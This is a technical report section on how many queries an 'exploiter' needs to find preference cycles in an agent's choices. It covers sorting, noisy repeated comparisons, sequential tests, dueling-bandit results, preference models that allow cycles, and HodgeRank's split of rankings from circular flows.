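Sorting everything has the best guarantee at this size. It also works better for small ε, because the average number of checks after a sort grows with 1/ε, whereas the number of random triples in the block construction grows with 1/ε². With 1,000 options, sorting needs fewer queries than random triples when ε is below about 0.004. At ε = 0.01, it needs fewer queries when there are fewer than about 190 options.

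An exploiter who does not know ε can start by querying all pairs among 30 options, which takes about 5% as many queries as a full sort. If there is no cycle, the answers put those 30 options in a chain, and the exploiter can continue the sort by inserting the other options into it.

### Sorting only a sample

The exploiter can also sort a random sample of options and check other options against it. Sorting 100 options takes at most 573 comparisons. The exploiter then draws two more options at random and finds the place of each in the sorted chain by binary search, using at most seven comparisons per option. If the two fall into different gaps and the agent prefers the lower one, the answers form a cycle.

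The method misses backward preferences between options in the same gap. When ε = 0.01, 2% of pairs are backward, and the method misses at most about half of them if the gaps are about as even as they would be for a transitive agent. The exploiter then needs to check about 100 pairs on average, using up to 15 comparisons for each. Including the sort and the final halving, the search takes about 2,100 comparisons instead of 9,000, and the number does not grow with *n*.

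The sample has to grow with *n* if some pairs matter more than others, for instance because the agent would pay a worthwhile fee for only a few kinds of swap. Chen, Fei and Patel (2024) analyse this problem in *Distribution-Free Testing of Decision Lists with a Sublinear Number of Queries*. Each pair has a weight, and the exploiter doesn't know the weights but can draw random pairs in proportion to them. The agent counts as far from transitive if removing all cycles requires changing pairs that carry at least a share ε of the total weight.

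In the hard case, the options form groups of five, each containing a cycle, while preferences between groups follow a single order. All the weight is on the pairs in these cycles. To find a cycle, the exploiter needs two pairs from the same group. With 10,000 options there are 2,000 groups, but the exploiter can expect a match after tens of draws, for the same reason that two people in a small crowd often share a birthday. The number of draws grows with √*n*.

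The exploiter must also recognise the match. Comparing every pair of drawn options would take a number of comparisons proportional to *n*. Chen and colleagues instead sort about √*n* options, place the drawn ones in the gaps, and compare only those that land in the same gap, as options from the same group usually do. For any weights, their full method needs about √*n*/ε queries, apart from logarithmic factors, and they prove that the number of queries must grow with √*n* for any method.

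### When the agent does not rank every pair

An agent that declines many comparisons can have far fewer cyclic triples. *The Removal Lemma for Tournaments* (Fox, Gishboliner and colleagues, 2018) compares tournaments with general directed graphs, where some pairs may have no arrow. In both, the number of arrows that must change to remove every cyclic triple determines a minimum number of such triples. This minimum shrinks like a power of ε in tournaments, but faster than any power in general directed graphs, so sampling random triples is an unreliable way to search them.

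Longer cycles are still easy to find if enough pairs are ranked. *Testing Properties of Directed Graphs* (2002) gives a test for directed graphs that needs about 1/ε² queries, up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of options. The test accepts every graph without cycles. *Near-Linear Lower Bounds for Testing Directed Acyclicity* (2026) points out that a test with this property can reject a graph only after finding a cycle.

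This changes if each option is linked to only a few others, as in a market where the agent will consider only a handful of swaps for each good. The number of arrows then grows with *n* rather than *n*², and the graph counts as far from acyclic if a fixed share of those arrows must be removed to break every cycle. The 2002 paper proved that the number of queries must grow at least with the cube root of *n*, and the 2026 paper raises this lower bound to almost *n*. An exploiter therefore needs far fewer queries if it can make the agent choose between any two options, although a forced choice may hide indifference.

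### Using prices as the order

If an agent states prices, the exploiter doesn't need to sort the options by pairwise comparison. With 1,000 options, 1,000 price questions produce a complete order, while binary insertion needs almost 9,000 comparisons. The exploiter then offers choices between random pairs until the agent chooses the option it priced lower. This is a preference reversal, and the exploiter can pump it as Lichtenstein pumped her student, without any halving.

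An agent whose choices are ε-far from transitive must also show reversals, because its prices put the options in an order and at least ε*n*² of its choices go against any order. When ε = 0.01 and no two prices are equal, a random pair has at least a 1 in 50 chance of being a reversal. The converse does not hold, because an agent with transitive choices can also show reversals.

The exploiter rarely needs to price every option. If one pair in 50 is a reversal, pricing both options in a random pair, asking for a choice, and repeating with new pairs takes 150 queries on average to find one. Reusing prices takes fewer queries. Eleven options form 55 pairs, so 11 pricing queries and 55 choices, 66 queries in total, are enough to expect about one reversal. A full price list is more useful for finding a profitable reversal, because the exploiter can start with the pairs whose prices differ most,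 although the agent may be less likely to choose the lower-priced option in those pairs.

If the agent answers only comparisons but prefers more money to less, sums of money can also serve as a chain that needs no sorting. Placing an option among 127 different sums takes seven comparisons. If two options land in different places and the agent chooses the lower one, the exploiter has a cyclic triple made up of the two options and a sum between them. Because this search uses only choices, it would miss many of the reversals that appear when the agent states prices.

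## Inconsistent answers to the same question: how often to repeat a query

The searches described so far assume that the agent always answers the same question in the same way. If it doesn't, they find cycles that don't exist. An agent that answers every comparison by flipping a coin has no preferences, yet a quarter of its triples look cyclic. An exploiter who tests ten separate triples on this agent will see at least one cycle 94% of the time.

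Even an agent with a consistent ranking can produce false cycles if it sometimes answers incorrectly. Suppose an agent ranks 100 options but picks the higher-ranked of two only 60% of the time. Asking about every pair once will produce about 38,800 cyclic triples on average. If the agent picks the higher-ranked option 90% of the time, the average is about 14,600, and at 99% it is about 1,600.

Repeating the questions helps, but the exploiter should not count the answers that first led it to a triple. It picked that triple out of many because the answers formed a cycle, so those answers are weak evidence that the cycle is real. If the agent actually ranks the three options but picks the higher-ranked option in each pair only 60% of the time, a fresh round of questions reproduces the false cycle at most 14% of the time. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Hüllermeier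 and El Mesaoudi-Paul, 2018) similarly warns that an observed win rate can be biased when the number of comparisons depends on earlier answers.

### How many repeats settle one pair

Suppose the agent chooses A over B with probability 1/2 + *h*, where *h* is the choice margin. The exploiter asks *N* times and goes with the majority. The majority can be wrong only if A's observed share falls short of its true value by at least *h*. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent answers strays from its expected value, puts the probability of this at no more than e^(−2*Nh*²). To keep it below an allowed error γ, the exploiter needs

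*N* ≥ ln(1/γ) / (2*h*²).

To keep the total error for a triple to 5%, the exploiter can allow each of the three pairs a third of that, so γ is 1/60 and ln(1/γ) is about 4.09. If the agent splits 60/40 on each pair, 205 repeats per pair are enough, or 615 queries for the triple. If it splits 90/10, 13 repeats per pair are enough, or 39 queries in total.

Hoeffding's inequality overestimates the number of repeats needed. By exact calculation, about 110 are enough for the 60/40 agent and five for the 90/10 agent. The formula is still a good guide to how that number changes with the margin and the allowed error. Halving the margin quadruples the number of repeats, but dividing the allowed error by ten adds only about 115 repeats per pair at 60/40.

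The exploiter must choose *h* before it knows the agent's true margin. If it plans for 60/40 and the agent really chooses 55/45, the majority answer from 205 repeats will be wrong about 7.5% of the time, rather than the intended 1.7%.

Repeating queries doesn't remove false cycles for the coin-flipping agent. The majority of 205 coin flips is itself a coin flip, so a quarter of triples still look cyclic. To guard against this, the exploiter can allow a third result, "too close to call". With 819 repeats, it can count A as preferred only if the agent picks A at least 55% of the time. An indifferent agent then has at most a 1 in 60 chance of reaching 55%, and an agent that favors A 60/40 has at most a 1 in 60 chance of falling short. This takes four times as many queries.

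### Stopping as soon as the answer is clear

Repeating every question a fixed number of times wastes queries on an agent that nearly always gives the same answer. But the exploiter can't simply check after each answer and stop once the majority would be convincing in a sample of fixed size, because even an agent that chooses at random between the two options will eventually produce such a majority if the exploiter keeps checking.

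Sequential tests allow for this repeated checking. Haddenhorst analyses the sequential probability ratio test, which goes back to Abraham Wald's work in the 1940s. In its simplest form, the exploiter tracks the lead, the difference between the number of times the agent has chosen A and the number of times it has chosen B. It stops when either option's lead reaches

ln((1 − γ)/γ) / ln((1/2 + *h*)/(1/2 − *h*)), rounded up.

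At 60/40, each answer for A multiplies the odds that A is the favoured option by 1.5, and each answer for B cancels one for A, so only the lead matters. With γ = 1/60, the required lead is 11. A lead of 11 for A is about 86 times as likely if A is favoured as if B is.

The lead grows by 2*h* per question on average, or 0.2 at 60/40, so the test takes an average of about 54 questions per pair. At that margin, no test that is at least as accurate takes fewer questions on average.

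| Agent's choices | Fixed repeats per pair | Fixed repeats with "too close to call" | Lead needed | Sequential test, average per pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55/45 | 819 | 3,276 | 21 | 204 |
| 60/40 | 205 | 819 | 11 | 54 |
| 75/25 | 33 | 132 | 4 | 7.8 |
| 90/10 | 13 | 52 | 2 | 2.4 |

The sequential test also ends sooner when the agent is more decisive than expected. If the exploiter plans for 60/40 and the agent chooses 90/10, the lead reaches 11 after about 14 questions. With an indifferent agent, the test takes 121 questions on average, and which of the two options it selects is random. Any single run can last much longer than average because the number of questions has no upper limit.

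Some tests do not require the exploiter to assume a margin. Haddenhorst describes one, based on a 1964 paper by Farrell, in which the required lead rises slowly with the number of questions. As the margin *h* shrinks, the average number of questions grows slightly faster than 1/*h*², by a factor of ln ln(1/*h*). Farrell showed that this factor is unavoidable.

Without an assumed margin, any reliable test will usually run forever on an indifferent agent. Such an agent is almost indistinguishable from one with a tiny preference for A, for which the test may name B with probability at most γ. So the test names B for the indifferent agent with probability at most γ. By the same argument, it names A with probability at most γ, so it stops with probability at most 2γ. With γ = 1/60, the test runs forever with probability at least 29/30, so the exploiter has to decide when to give up.

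### Dueling bandits and the cost of testing transitivity

Machine-learning researchers call the study of noisy comparisons "dueling bandits". In an ordinary multi-armed bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses one of several arms and receives a numerical reward. In the dueling version, it chooses two arms and is told only which one wins. The arms correspond to the options in this report, and the duels to comparisons. Most of this research aims to find the best arm or a full ranking, and many of the methods assume some form of transitivity.

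Haddenhorst and colleagues studied how to test that assumption. Their main test checks whether an agent satisfies weak stochastic transitivity. An agent with no indifferent pairs satisfies this condition exactly when its more frequent choices contain no cycle. The test assumes that every pair has a margin above some known *h*, and it limits both false reports of a cycle and missed cycles.

They prove that confirming weak stochastic transitivity for *n* options takes on the order of *n*² ln(1/γ)/*h*² queries, where γ is now the allowed error of the whole test. As with exact answers, the test must settle the direction of every pair of options that aren't neighbours in the order, and each such pair now takes on the order of ln(1/γ)/*h*² queries.

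Near-ties can account for most of the queries. The full version of the bound sums 1/*h*² over all these pairs, where *h* is each pair's own margin. One pair with a margin of 0.01 contributes as much as a hundred pairs with a margin of 0.1.

With 100 options, a 60/40 split on every choice and a 5% limit on both error rates, this kind of argument gives a minimum of about 158,000 queries on average. The simplest method of Haddenhorst and colleagues repeats every comparison 576 times, for a total of 2.85 million queries. Sequential tests reduce the average to about 710,000. Much of the remaining gap above the minimum exists because the method decides nearly 5,000 comparisons separately, each with an error limit far below 5%.

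Stronger forms of transitivity are harder to test. In the earlier example, strong stochastic transitivity required the agent to choose A over C at least 80% of the time. An agent that does so 79% of the time violates the condition, but distinguishing it from one that does so exactly 80% of the time, with 5% error rates, takes at least about 8,600 questions on average. If the violating agent chooses A 79.9% of the time, it takes about a hundred times as many.

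Since the difference can be arbitrarily small, Haddenhorst and colleagues prove that no test of the strong condition has a finite expected length in the worst case. The same is true of several intermediate conditions. The weak condition does not have this problem because its only threshold is one half, and the assumed margin keeps every pair away from one half.

The result does not rule out detecting a flagrant violation quickly, and an exploiter looking for cycles only needs to test the weak condition.

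### Confirming a cycle and ruling one out

The improved test of Haddenhorst and colleagues exploits the difference between these two tasks. It runs a sequential test on each pair and draws an arrow between the two options when the test finishes. If the arrows form a cycle, it stops and reports a violation. It reports transitivity only when no outcome of the unfinished pairs could create a cycle. With 100 options, reporting transitivity requires settling at least 4,900 of the 4,950 pairs, the same minimum as for exact answers, while confirming a cyclic triple requires settling three.

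At 60/40, the exploiter needs about 160 queries to test one suspected triple, compared with about 710,000 to rule out all cycles. It needs even fewer than 160 if it mainly wants to avoid false cycles and can tolerate missing a real one. Suppose it suspects that the agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If this is wrong, at least one of the three preferences runs the other way, and the exploiter will confirm the false cycle only if its test of that pair gives the wrong result. A 5% error rate on each pair therefore limits the risk of a false confirmation to 5%, so the exploiter doesn't need to split the 5% among the three pairs.

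The required lead is then 8, and confirming a real cycle takes about 111 queries. The exploiter can also abandon the triple as soon as the result for one pair contradicts the suspected cycle. However, the test rejects about 11% of real cycles. If the exploiter expects to check ten suspected triples, it should divide the 5% by ten, which raises the required lead to 14.

These figures apply to fresh answers about a triple the exploiter has already chosen. A test that checks every pair and reports the first cycle it finds needs a much stricter standard, because one wrongly inferred preference is usually enough to create a false cycle.

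When the limits on false cycles and missed cycles are both 5%, the improved test allows each pair an error of 5% divided by 4,917. For false cycles alone, however, the paper's formula divides the limit only by the number of options, here 100. The resulting error of 0.05% per pair is too lenient, because it would produce about 2.5 wrong arrows on average across 4,950 pairs. The formula is safe with equal limits because the stricter figure applies, but it is unreliable if an exploiter raises the limit on missed cycles.

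### Simulated agents with and without cycles

Haddenhorst and colleagues compared their improved test with one that settles every pair. In one experiment, they used four agents that each had six options and split 60/40 on every pair, and they picked the pairs to query at random. Both tests had error limits of 5% and assumed a margin of only 0.01. The thesis adds a third test, which stops at the first cycle but assumes no margin. The figures are averages over 100 runs, and the cycle counts include cycles of every length.

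| Cycles in the agent's preferences | Settle every pair | Stop at first cycle | Stop at first cycle, no assumed margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25,919 | 25,639 | 18,811 |
| 1 | 25,170 | 10,609 | 6,963 |
| 9 | 25,599 | 8,988 | 4,518 |
| 28 | 26,014 | 9,063 | 4,716 |

Testing stopped sooner when there were more cycles, but most of the speedup came from the first cycle. Going from nine cycles to 28 made no real difference. The test that settles every pair didn't stop any sooner when there were cycles.

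In another experiment, the researchers generated random agents with margins of at least 0.05. As the number of options rose from four to eight, the improved test's average number of comparisons rose from 4,081 to 48,502 for transitive agents, but only from 3,022 to 7,067 for agents with cycles. The 2021 paper describes the average for agents with cycles as mostly decreasing, which the thesis corrects to slightly increasing. The version without an assumed margin needed 1,558 comparisons with four options and 1,039 with eight.

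The totals are high for six options mainly because the tests were set up for a margin of 0.01 when the real one was 0.1. The improved test required a lead of 139, which takes about 695 questions per pair, when a lead of 14 would have been enough. Haddenhorst also ran a version that assumed the correct margin and asked only about pairs that were still undecided. It took an average of 1,097 comparisons for the cycle-free agent and 829 for the agent with nine cycles. It reported a false cycle in three of the 100 runs with the cycle-free agent, which is within the 5% limit.

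Nine cycles saved only about a quarter of the comparisons in that version, because it spreads its questions evenly over the open pairs and most pairs reach the required lead at about the same time. An exploiter who used the same lead of 14 but concentrated on one cyclic triple would finish in about 210 queries. It is therefore better to find a promising triple with a few questions and then repeat queries only within that triple.

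### Tests for an overall favourite

The check for a favourite, or Condorcet winner, which is an option the agent prefers to every other, also works with noisy answers. Haddenhorst, Bengs and colleagues give a method in *Testification of Condorcet Winners in Dueling Bandits* that finds the favourite or reports that there is none. It follows the knockout procedure for exact answers but uses a sequential test to decide each match.

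Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of queries is of order *nh*⁻² ln(1/γ), and provably no method can do better in the worst case. With 100 options and 60/40 choices, 192 matches of about 95 queries each add up to roughly 18,000 queries, about a fortieth of what the full transitivity test requires.

The method needs fewer comparisons partly because it requires less certainty about the result of each match. It can wrongly report that there is no favourite only if the true favourite appears to lose one of its 99 matches, so mistakes between other options do no harm. In 25,000 simulated runs with five options, it was right more often than a method that used the same number of comparisons to pick a candidate and then verify it.

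If there is no favourite, every option loses to another, so those losses must contain a cycle, as with exact answers. But when answers are noisy, one of the arrows in the cycle can be wrong even if it is true that there is no favourite. The exploiter should therefore shorten the cycle to a triple and confirm it with fresh queries.

Saad, Thuot and Verzelen (2026), in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*, study how many queries it takes to identify a favourite that is known to exist. There are two ways to do it:

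- **Show that the favourite beats everything.** Apart from logarithmic factors, the cost is ln(1/γ) times the sum of 1/*h*² over the favourite's own comparisons.
- **Show that every other option loses to something.** The exploiter has to find an opponent that clearly beats each option, and then ask often enough to be sure of the result. Finding a suitable opponent is cheaper when there are many of them, and being sure is cheaper when the defeat is lopsided.

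Suppose the favourite beats each of 99 other options only 51% of the time. The sum for the direct route is then 990,000, before the factor for certainty. But if each of the others loses 90/10 to ten options, the figure for the second route is about 7,000. Saad and colleagues give an algorithm that automatically achieves the lower of the two query counts, and they prove lower bounds that match this count up to logarithmic factors. In their simulations with 100 to 900 options, the algorithm's query count grew more slowly than those of two earlier methods.

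If the agent's preferences are transitive, the second-best option loses only to the favourite, so the exploiter has to make that comparison even if it is very close. The second route can avoid every comparison with the favourite only if each remaining option loses to another remaining option. By the same reasoning as before, those losses contain a cycle. So an exploiter who finds that every option below the favourite clearly loses to another of them has also found a cycle, subject to confirmation.

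The algorithm's guarantee covers only agents that have a favourite, and the algorithm does not test whether one exists. It is also unsafe to plan for only the average number of queries, because Saad and colleagues show that unlucky runs can exceed that average by a factor as large as the number of options.

### When repeated answers are not independent

All these counts assume that each answer is independent of earlier ones and that the probabilities stay the same. Busa-Fekete and colleagues list both as standard assumptions in the dueling-bandit literature. The simulations above satisfy them by construction, but a real agent may not.

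Repeats of the same question can share a bias. Suppose an agent is indifferent between A, B and C but chooses whichever option is listed first 60% of the time. An exploiter always lists A before B, B before C, and C before A. With 205 repeats per pair, it will find the false cycle A over B, B over C, C over A more than 99% of the time. Swapping the order in half of each pair's repeats brings the expected split to 50/50, and the "too close to call" rule can then reject the cycle.

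Biases from wording are harder to cancel, because the exploiter may not know which way they shift the answers. They can also make repeated answers correlated. If any two answers to a question have a correlation of ρ, then *N* repeats carry as much information as *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)ρ) independent answers. With ρ = 0.05, 205 repeats are equivalent to only about 18 independent answers, and even a million are equivalent to fewer than 20. Spreading the queries over many wordings is therefore better than repeating one wording many times.

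The exploiter can check the answers for some of these problems. If an agent chooses 60/40 independently each time, consecutive answers should agree 52% of the time, so 90% agreement would show that answers carry over from one question to the next. Comparing the first half of the answers with the second can reveal a change in preferences. With 205 repeats, a shift from 60% to 40% would usually be noticeable, but one of five percentage points would not.

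If an agent remembers its earlier answers, false cycles can look certain. Suppose it flips a coin the first time it sees a pair and gives the same answer every time after that. A test that repeats each query until one answer leads by 11 will stop after 11 identical answers, and a quarter of triples will look like cycles, with no sign of noise.

An agent with memory can also hide its cycles on purpose. If it has chosen A over B and B over C, it can choose A over C to stay consistent, even if it would have chosen C when asked about that pair alone. The exploiter then sees no cyclic triple, however often it repeats the questions. But the agent's ranking will depend on the order of the questions, so an exploiter with several copies of the agent can detect this by questioning each copy in a different order.

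Asking each question to a fresh copy of the agent removes the effects of memory, but not biases that all the copies share. If the copies have different preference orderings, their combined answers can also form a cycle that no single copy has. When a live agent remembers its answers, the exploiter gets only one answer to each question that isn't influenced by an earlier answer to the same question.

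## Choosing the next query with a statistical model

Most of the searches described so far treat options as unrelated labels, so an answer about a mug and a pen gives no hint about a cup and a pencil. With a statistical model, a searcher can use answers about some pairs to predict answers about others, and then pick the query whose answer should be most useful. This saves many queries when the aim is to learn a ranking. An exploiter who wants a cycle needs a different model and a different aim, because the usual ones direct queries away from the pairs that would reveal it.

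### Prior, query, update, repeat

Computer scientists call this approach active preference learning. It is a form of Bayesian experimental design, which runs in a loop:

1. Start with a prior, which gives a probability to every pattern of preferences the agent might have.
2. For each possible query, calculate how much the answer should reduce the uncertainty on average.
3. Ask the query with the largest expected reduction.
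4. Use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities in the light of the answer, and go back to step 2.

The usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy, H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, in bits. A fair coin flip has an entropy of one bit and a certainty has none. If θ stands for the agent's preferences and *y* for its answer to query *q*, the expected information gain is

IG(*q*) = H(θ) − E[H(θ | *y*)],

or the uncertainty now minus the average uncertainty after the answer. The same quantity equals H(*y*) − E[H(*y* | θ)], which is often easier to compute. Here the first term measures how unpredictable the answer is, and the second subtracts whatever part of that is mere noise. If the exploiter already knows that the agent flips a coin between two options, the answer is unpredictable but the gain is zero.

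The rule is greedy, meaning it looks only one query ahead. Ray (2015), in a thesis on adaptive experiments, notes that finding the best full sequence of queries, or even a close approximation to it, is NP-hard.

The gain depends heavily on the prior. For example, suppose there are three options and the agent always gives the same answer to the same query. One exploiter might assign equal probability to the six possible orders and none to cycles. Another might assign equal probability to all eight patterns of answers, including the two cyclic ones.

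| Query | Gain if only orders are possible | Gain if cycles are possible |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| B against C, after A over B | 0.92 bits | 1 bit |
| C against A, after A over B and B over C | 0 bits | 1 bit |

The third query is the only one that could expose a cycle, but the first exploiter assigns it no value because it has only one possible order left after the second answer.

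### Why utility models cannot contain a cycle

The most common preference models rule out cycles, though few researchers would explicitly write down a prior that does so. The Bradley–Terry model gives each option a utility *u*, and the agent chooses A over B with probability 1/(1 + e^(−(*u*_A − *u*_B))). Thurstone's model uses a normal curve instead of this logistic one. A Gaussian process over utility adds the assumption that options with similar features have similar utilities, which lets the exploiter predict choices between options it has never asked about.

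In all three models, the favoured option has the higher utility. A cycle would need *u*_A > *u*_B > *u*_C > *u*_A, which is impossible. Lee and Chen (2025) point out in *Pairwise Comparisons without Stochastic Transitivity* that most statistical models for comparisons assume such a hidden overall ranking. Under these models, individual answers can still form a cycle, but only because of noise.

More data does not correct the mistake. Suppose an agent chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each 90% of the time. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three options the same utility, so it predicts a 50/50 split on every pair, just as it would for an indifferent agent.

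The models also affect which queries the exploiter asks. Under Bradley–Terry, odds multiply along a chain. If the agent chooses A over B 95% of the time (19 to 1) and B over C 90% of the time (9 to 1), the model predicts A over C at 171 to 1. The answer seems almost certain, so asking the agent to choose between A and C has little expected value.

*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives a greedy rule that makes this explicit. The rule computes a confidence interval for the difference in utility between the two options in each pair, and scores the pair by the smaller of the upper bound and minus the lower bound. It then queries the pair with the highest score. A pair with an interval from −0.8 to 1.2 scores 0.8, so it is queried before a pair with an interval from 3 to 7, which scores −3. The sampling rule in *Utility Engineering*, a study of language models discussed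 later, also favours pairs with similar estimated utilities. Such rules mostly query options that are close together in the ranking, but a single flipped preference creates a cycle only if the two options are not adjacent.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) still uses Bradley–Terry. A robot shows a person two possible movements and asks which is better. The model has an extra set of weights for how much each feature influences each answer, and the robot uses information gain to choose movements that differ in the features it still has to learn about. If the person's attention moved from one feature to another between queries, the answers could form a cycle. In the model, shifting attention would explain the cycle, because the underlying reward still ranks every movement.

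### Probe-Rank and the missing comparison

Relying on transitivity can save many queries. *Active Ranking without Strong Stochastic Transitivity* (Lou, Jin and colleagues, 2022) gives an example with three options. The agent chooses 1 over 2 and 2 over 3 in 80% of trials each, but chooses 1 over 3 with a margin of only about 0.001. Finding which of 1 and 3 the agent prefers by querying that pair directly would take on the order of a million queries.

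Their algorithm, Probe-Rank, avoids this:

1. It queries the open pairs in rounds. Each round can detect a margin half as large as the one before, and takes somewhat more than four times as many queries per pair.
2. When one option of a pair is clearly ahead, it draws an arrow between the two, and then adds every other arrow that follows by transitivity.
3. It makes no further comparisons between options that an arrow already connects.

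In the example, the preferences in the first two pairs are clear within a few hundred queries. Probe-Rank then infers that 1 is preferred to 3 and stops querying the third pair.

Now suppose that the agent chooses 3 over 1 in 55% of trials, so that its preferences form a cycle. Probe-Rank will usually still settle the two lopsided pairs first and wrongly infer that the agent prefers 1 to 3. As with binary insertion, no later answer can contradict this. In a cycle, Probe-Rank tends to skip the comparison with the smallest margin.

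Lou and colleagues assume weak stochastic transitivity from the start, so this is not a flaw in a ranking algorithm. They prove an upper bound on the number of queries that depends only on the margins between neighbours in the ranking. They tested Probe-Rank only in simulations, with 10 to 100 options and agents that all had a true ranking. It recovered that ranking in every run. It needed fewer queries than the leading rival algorithm when pairs far apart in the ranking were the hard ones to compare, but more in some other settings with many options.

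### Models that allow cycles

The simplest way to allow cycles is to give each pair its own number, *g*(A, B), which is positive if the agent favours A and negative if it favours B. The only requirement is that *g*(A, B) = −*g*(B, A). A utility model also requires that *g*(A, B) = *f*(A) − *f*(B) for some utility function *f*. *Learning Inconsistent Preferences with Gaussian Processes* (Chau, González and Sejdinovic, 2020) removes this restriction.

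Both versions start from a kernel *k*, a measure of similarity that is 1 for identical options and close to 0 for very different ones. The kernel determines how strongly an answer about A and B bears on a question about C and D:

- In the utility model, the covariance is *k*(A, C) + *k*(B, D) − *k*(A, D) − *k*(B, C).
- In the general model, it is *k*(A, C)*k*(B, D) − *k*(A, D)*k*(B, C).

Because the first formula uses sums, it links two pairs that share just one option, while the second requires each option in one pair to resemble its counterpart in the other. With the second formula, an answer about a mug and a pen helps to predict the choice between a cup and a pencil, but if A, B and C are all very different, preferring A to B and B to C gives no information about A and C. Chau and colleagues took this second kernel from earlier work and prove that, with a suitable *k*, the model can approximate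 any preference function that is continuous, bounded and approaches zero at the extremes.

In their simulations, each of 30 options belonged to a hidden group, and a different utility function applied to each combination of groups. As the number of groups rose from one to five, the utility model's accuracy fell significantly, while the general model's stayed fairly stable. With only one group, preferences followed a ranking, and the utility model predicted better when there were few comparisons to learn from. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) raises the question of why we shouldn't always use the model with fewer assumptions. The one-group result helps to answer it, because correctly assuming a ranking lets the model learn more from each answer.

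Chau and colleagues also predicted the outcomes of real contests and the direction of citations between papers.

| Data | Utility model | General model | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chameleon contests | 51% | 78% | 71% |
| Flat lizard contests | 80% | 83% | 77% |
| NFL matches | 51% | 59% | 65% |
| Citations | 66% | 74% | 62% |

Chau and colleagues interpret the general model's lead over the utility model as evidence that inconsistent preferences are widespread. The logistic regression results in the last column make this doubtful. They trained the logistic regression on every pair in both orders, which makes its two sets of weights equal and opposite. It therefore gives each option a single score and, like the utility model, cannot represent a cycle. Yet it did far better than the utility model on the chameleons, and best of all the models on the NFL matches, which they describe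 as highly non-rankable. Cycles therefore cannot explain all of the utility model's poor results. Also, none of these data are the preferences of a single agent.

The blade-chest model of Chen and Joachims (2016) doesn't need features. It learns two positions for each option, a "blade" for attack and a "chest" for defence, and in one version the advantage of A over B is

blade(A) · chest(B) − blade(B) · chest(A).

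Two dimensions are enough for the model to represent a cycle. If A is at 12 o'clock, B at 4 and C at 8, we can choose the blades and chests so that each option beats whatever lies within the next half-turn clockwise. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. If every blade and chest has length one, the model can give each win a probability of 85%. According to Chau and colleagues, Chen and Joachims found substantial intransitivity in data from online video games.

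But no fourth option on this clock can beat A, B and C, because the three never fit within one half-turn. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) tested models on sets of four chatbot responses in which three formed a cycle and the fourth beat them all. Accuracy rose first from 50% to 75% as the models learned which response was best, and then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. Knowing the best response settles three of the six pairs, and guessing the other three gives 75% overall. A rival model limited to two dimensions failed to learn the cycle. The paper's own model, which has separate parts for ranking and cycles, learned the best response faster and ended up more accurate. However, the researchers created the cycles artificially, by judging each pair of responses on a different quality, such as honesty or helpfulness.

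### Separating the ranking from the circle

HodgeRank performs a similar separation on data the exploiter already has. As described in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (Jiang, Lim and colleagues, 2008), it takes a number for each pair of options that says how strongly one is preferred, and finds the scores whose differences come closest to these numbers. What remains after subtracting those differences is circular. The method needs only a least-squares fit, so it avoids the NP-hard problem of finding the fewest preferences to flip.

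Suppose the agent favours A over B by 3, B over C by 2, and A over C by 2. The best scores put A two points above B and B one point above C. The remainder is a flow of 1 from A to B, 1 from B to C, and 1 from C to A:

| Pair | Observed strength | Ranking part | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B over C | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| C over A | −2 | −3 | 1 |

Jiang and colleagues call the sum of the observed strengths around the triple its curl, which here is 3 + 2 − 2 = 3. A nonzero curl means that the strengths do not add up, but the preferences need not form a cycle. Here they don't, because the agent still prefers A to C. A cycle would appear only if the circular part were larger than 3, the widest gap in the ranking part.

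The curl is more useful when the agent states exchange rates. Jiang and colleagues show that if the strengths are logarithms of exchange rates, the curl is zero exactly when there is no triangular arbitrage. Suppose an agent will exchange one A for two B, one B for three C, and one A for five C, in either direction. An exploiter can give the agent five C for one A, swap the A for two B, and swap those for six C. The exploiter gains one C each time it repeats these trades, even though the agent consistently values A above B and B above C. As with preference reversals, an exploiter who only asked the agent to choose between items would miss this pump.

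When some pairs have no data, the circular part can also include longer loops. Jiang and colleagues give an example with a ring of six options in which every triple with complete data is consistent. The exploiter would need to make some of the missing comparisons to shorten such a ring to a triple.

They also applied the method to Netflix ratings of six films. Even with the best-fitting ranking, the circular part accounted for 30% of the total sum of squares. The two most inconsistent triples both contained *Witness* and *October Sky*, whose order depended on the ranking method. The ratings came from many viewers, so they do not show that any one viewer had cyclic preferences. An exploiter could still use large residuals to decide which triples to test first.

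### A score for cyclic triples

Once the exploiter has a model that allows cycles, it can give each triple a score for how likely it is to be cyclic:

score = *p*(AB) *p*(BC) *p*(CA) + *p*(BA) *p*(CB) *p*(AC).

Here *p*(AB) is the probability, given the answers so far, that A is the favoured option of the pair. It is not the share of trials in which the agent chooses A. If the exploiter is certain that the agent chooses A 60% of the time, *p*(AB) is 1.

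Suppose *p*(AB) is 0.95 and *p*(BC) is 0.90. If the exploiter knows nothing about how the agent ranks A and C, *p*(CA) is 0.5, and the score is 0.4275 + 0.0025, or about 0.43. If a utility model puts *p*(CA) at 0.02, the score is 0.0171 + 0.0049, or about 0.02. The exploiter would put the triple near the top of the list in the first case and might never test it in the second.

Under a utility model, the true probability of a cycle is zero, so even 0.02 is too high. The formula gives a positive number because it treats the three pairs as independent. For a model that links pairs, the exploiter should instead draw many complete sets of preferences from the model and count how often the triple is cyclic.

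The figure of 0.43 is usually too optimistic. It suits an agent whose preferences were set by coin flips, for which a quarter of all triples are cyclic. More generally, if the base rate of cycles is β and the exploiter has found a chain A over B over C, the probability that the agent prefers C to A is

3β / (1 + 2β).

This is 50% when β is 25%, but only 5.8% when β is 2%, which lowers the score in the example to about 0.05. The utility model's 2% would be about right for an agent with a base rate of 0.7%.

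A low score can still be the best one available. With a base rate of 2%, and about 2⅓ comparisons on average to test a triple it knows nothing about, the exploiter would need about 117 comparisons per cycle. Closing a chain takes one comparison and succeeds 5.8% of the time, or about 17 comparisons per cycle, not counting those that built the chains. One answer can also test several triples at once if the agent places several options between A and C.

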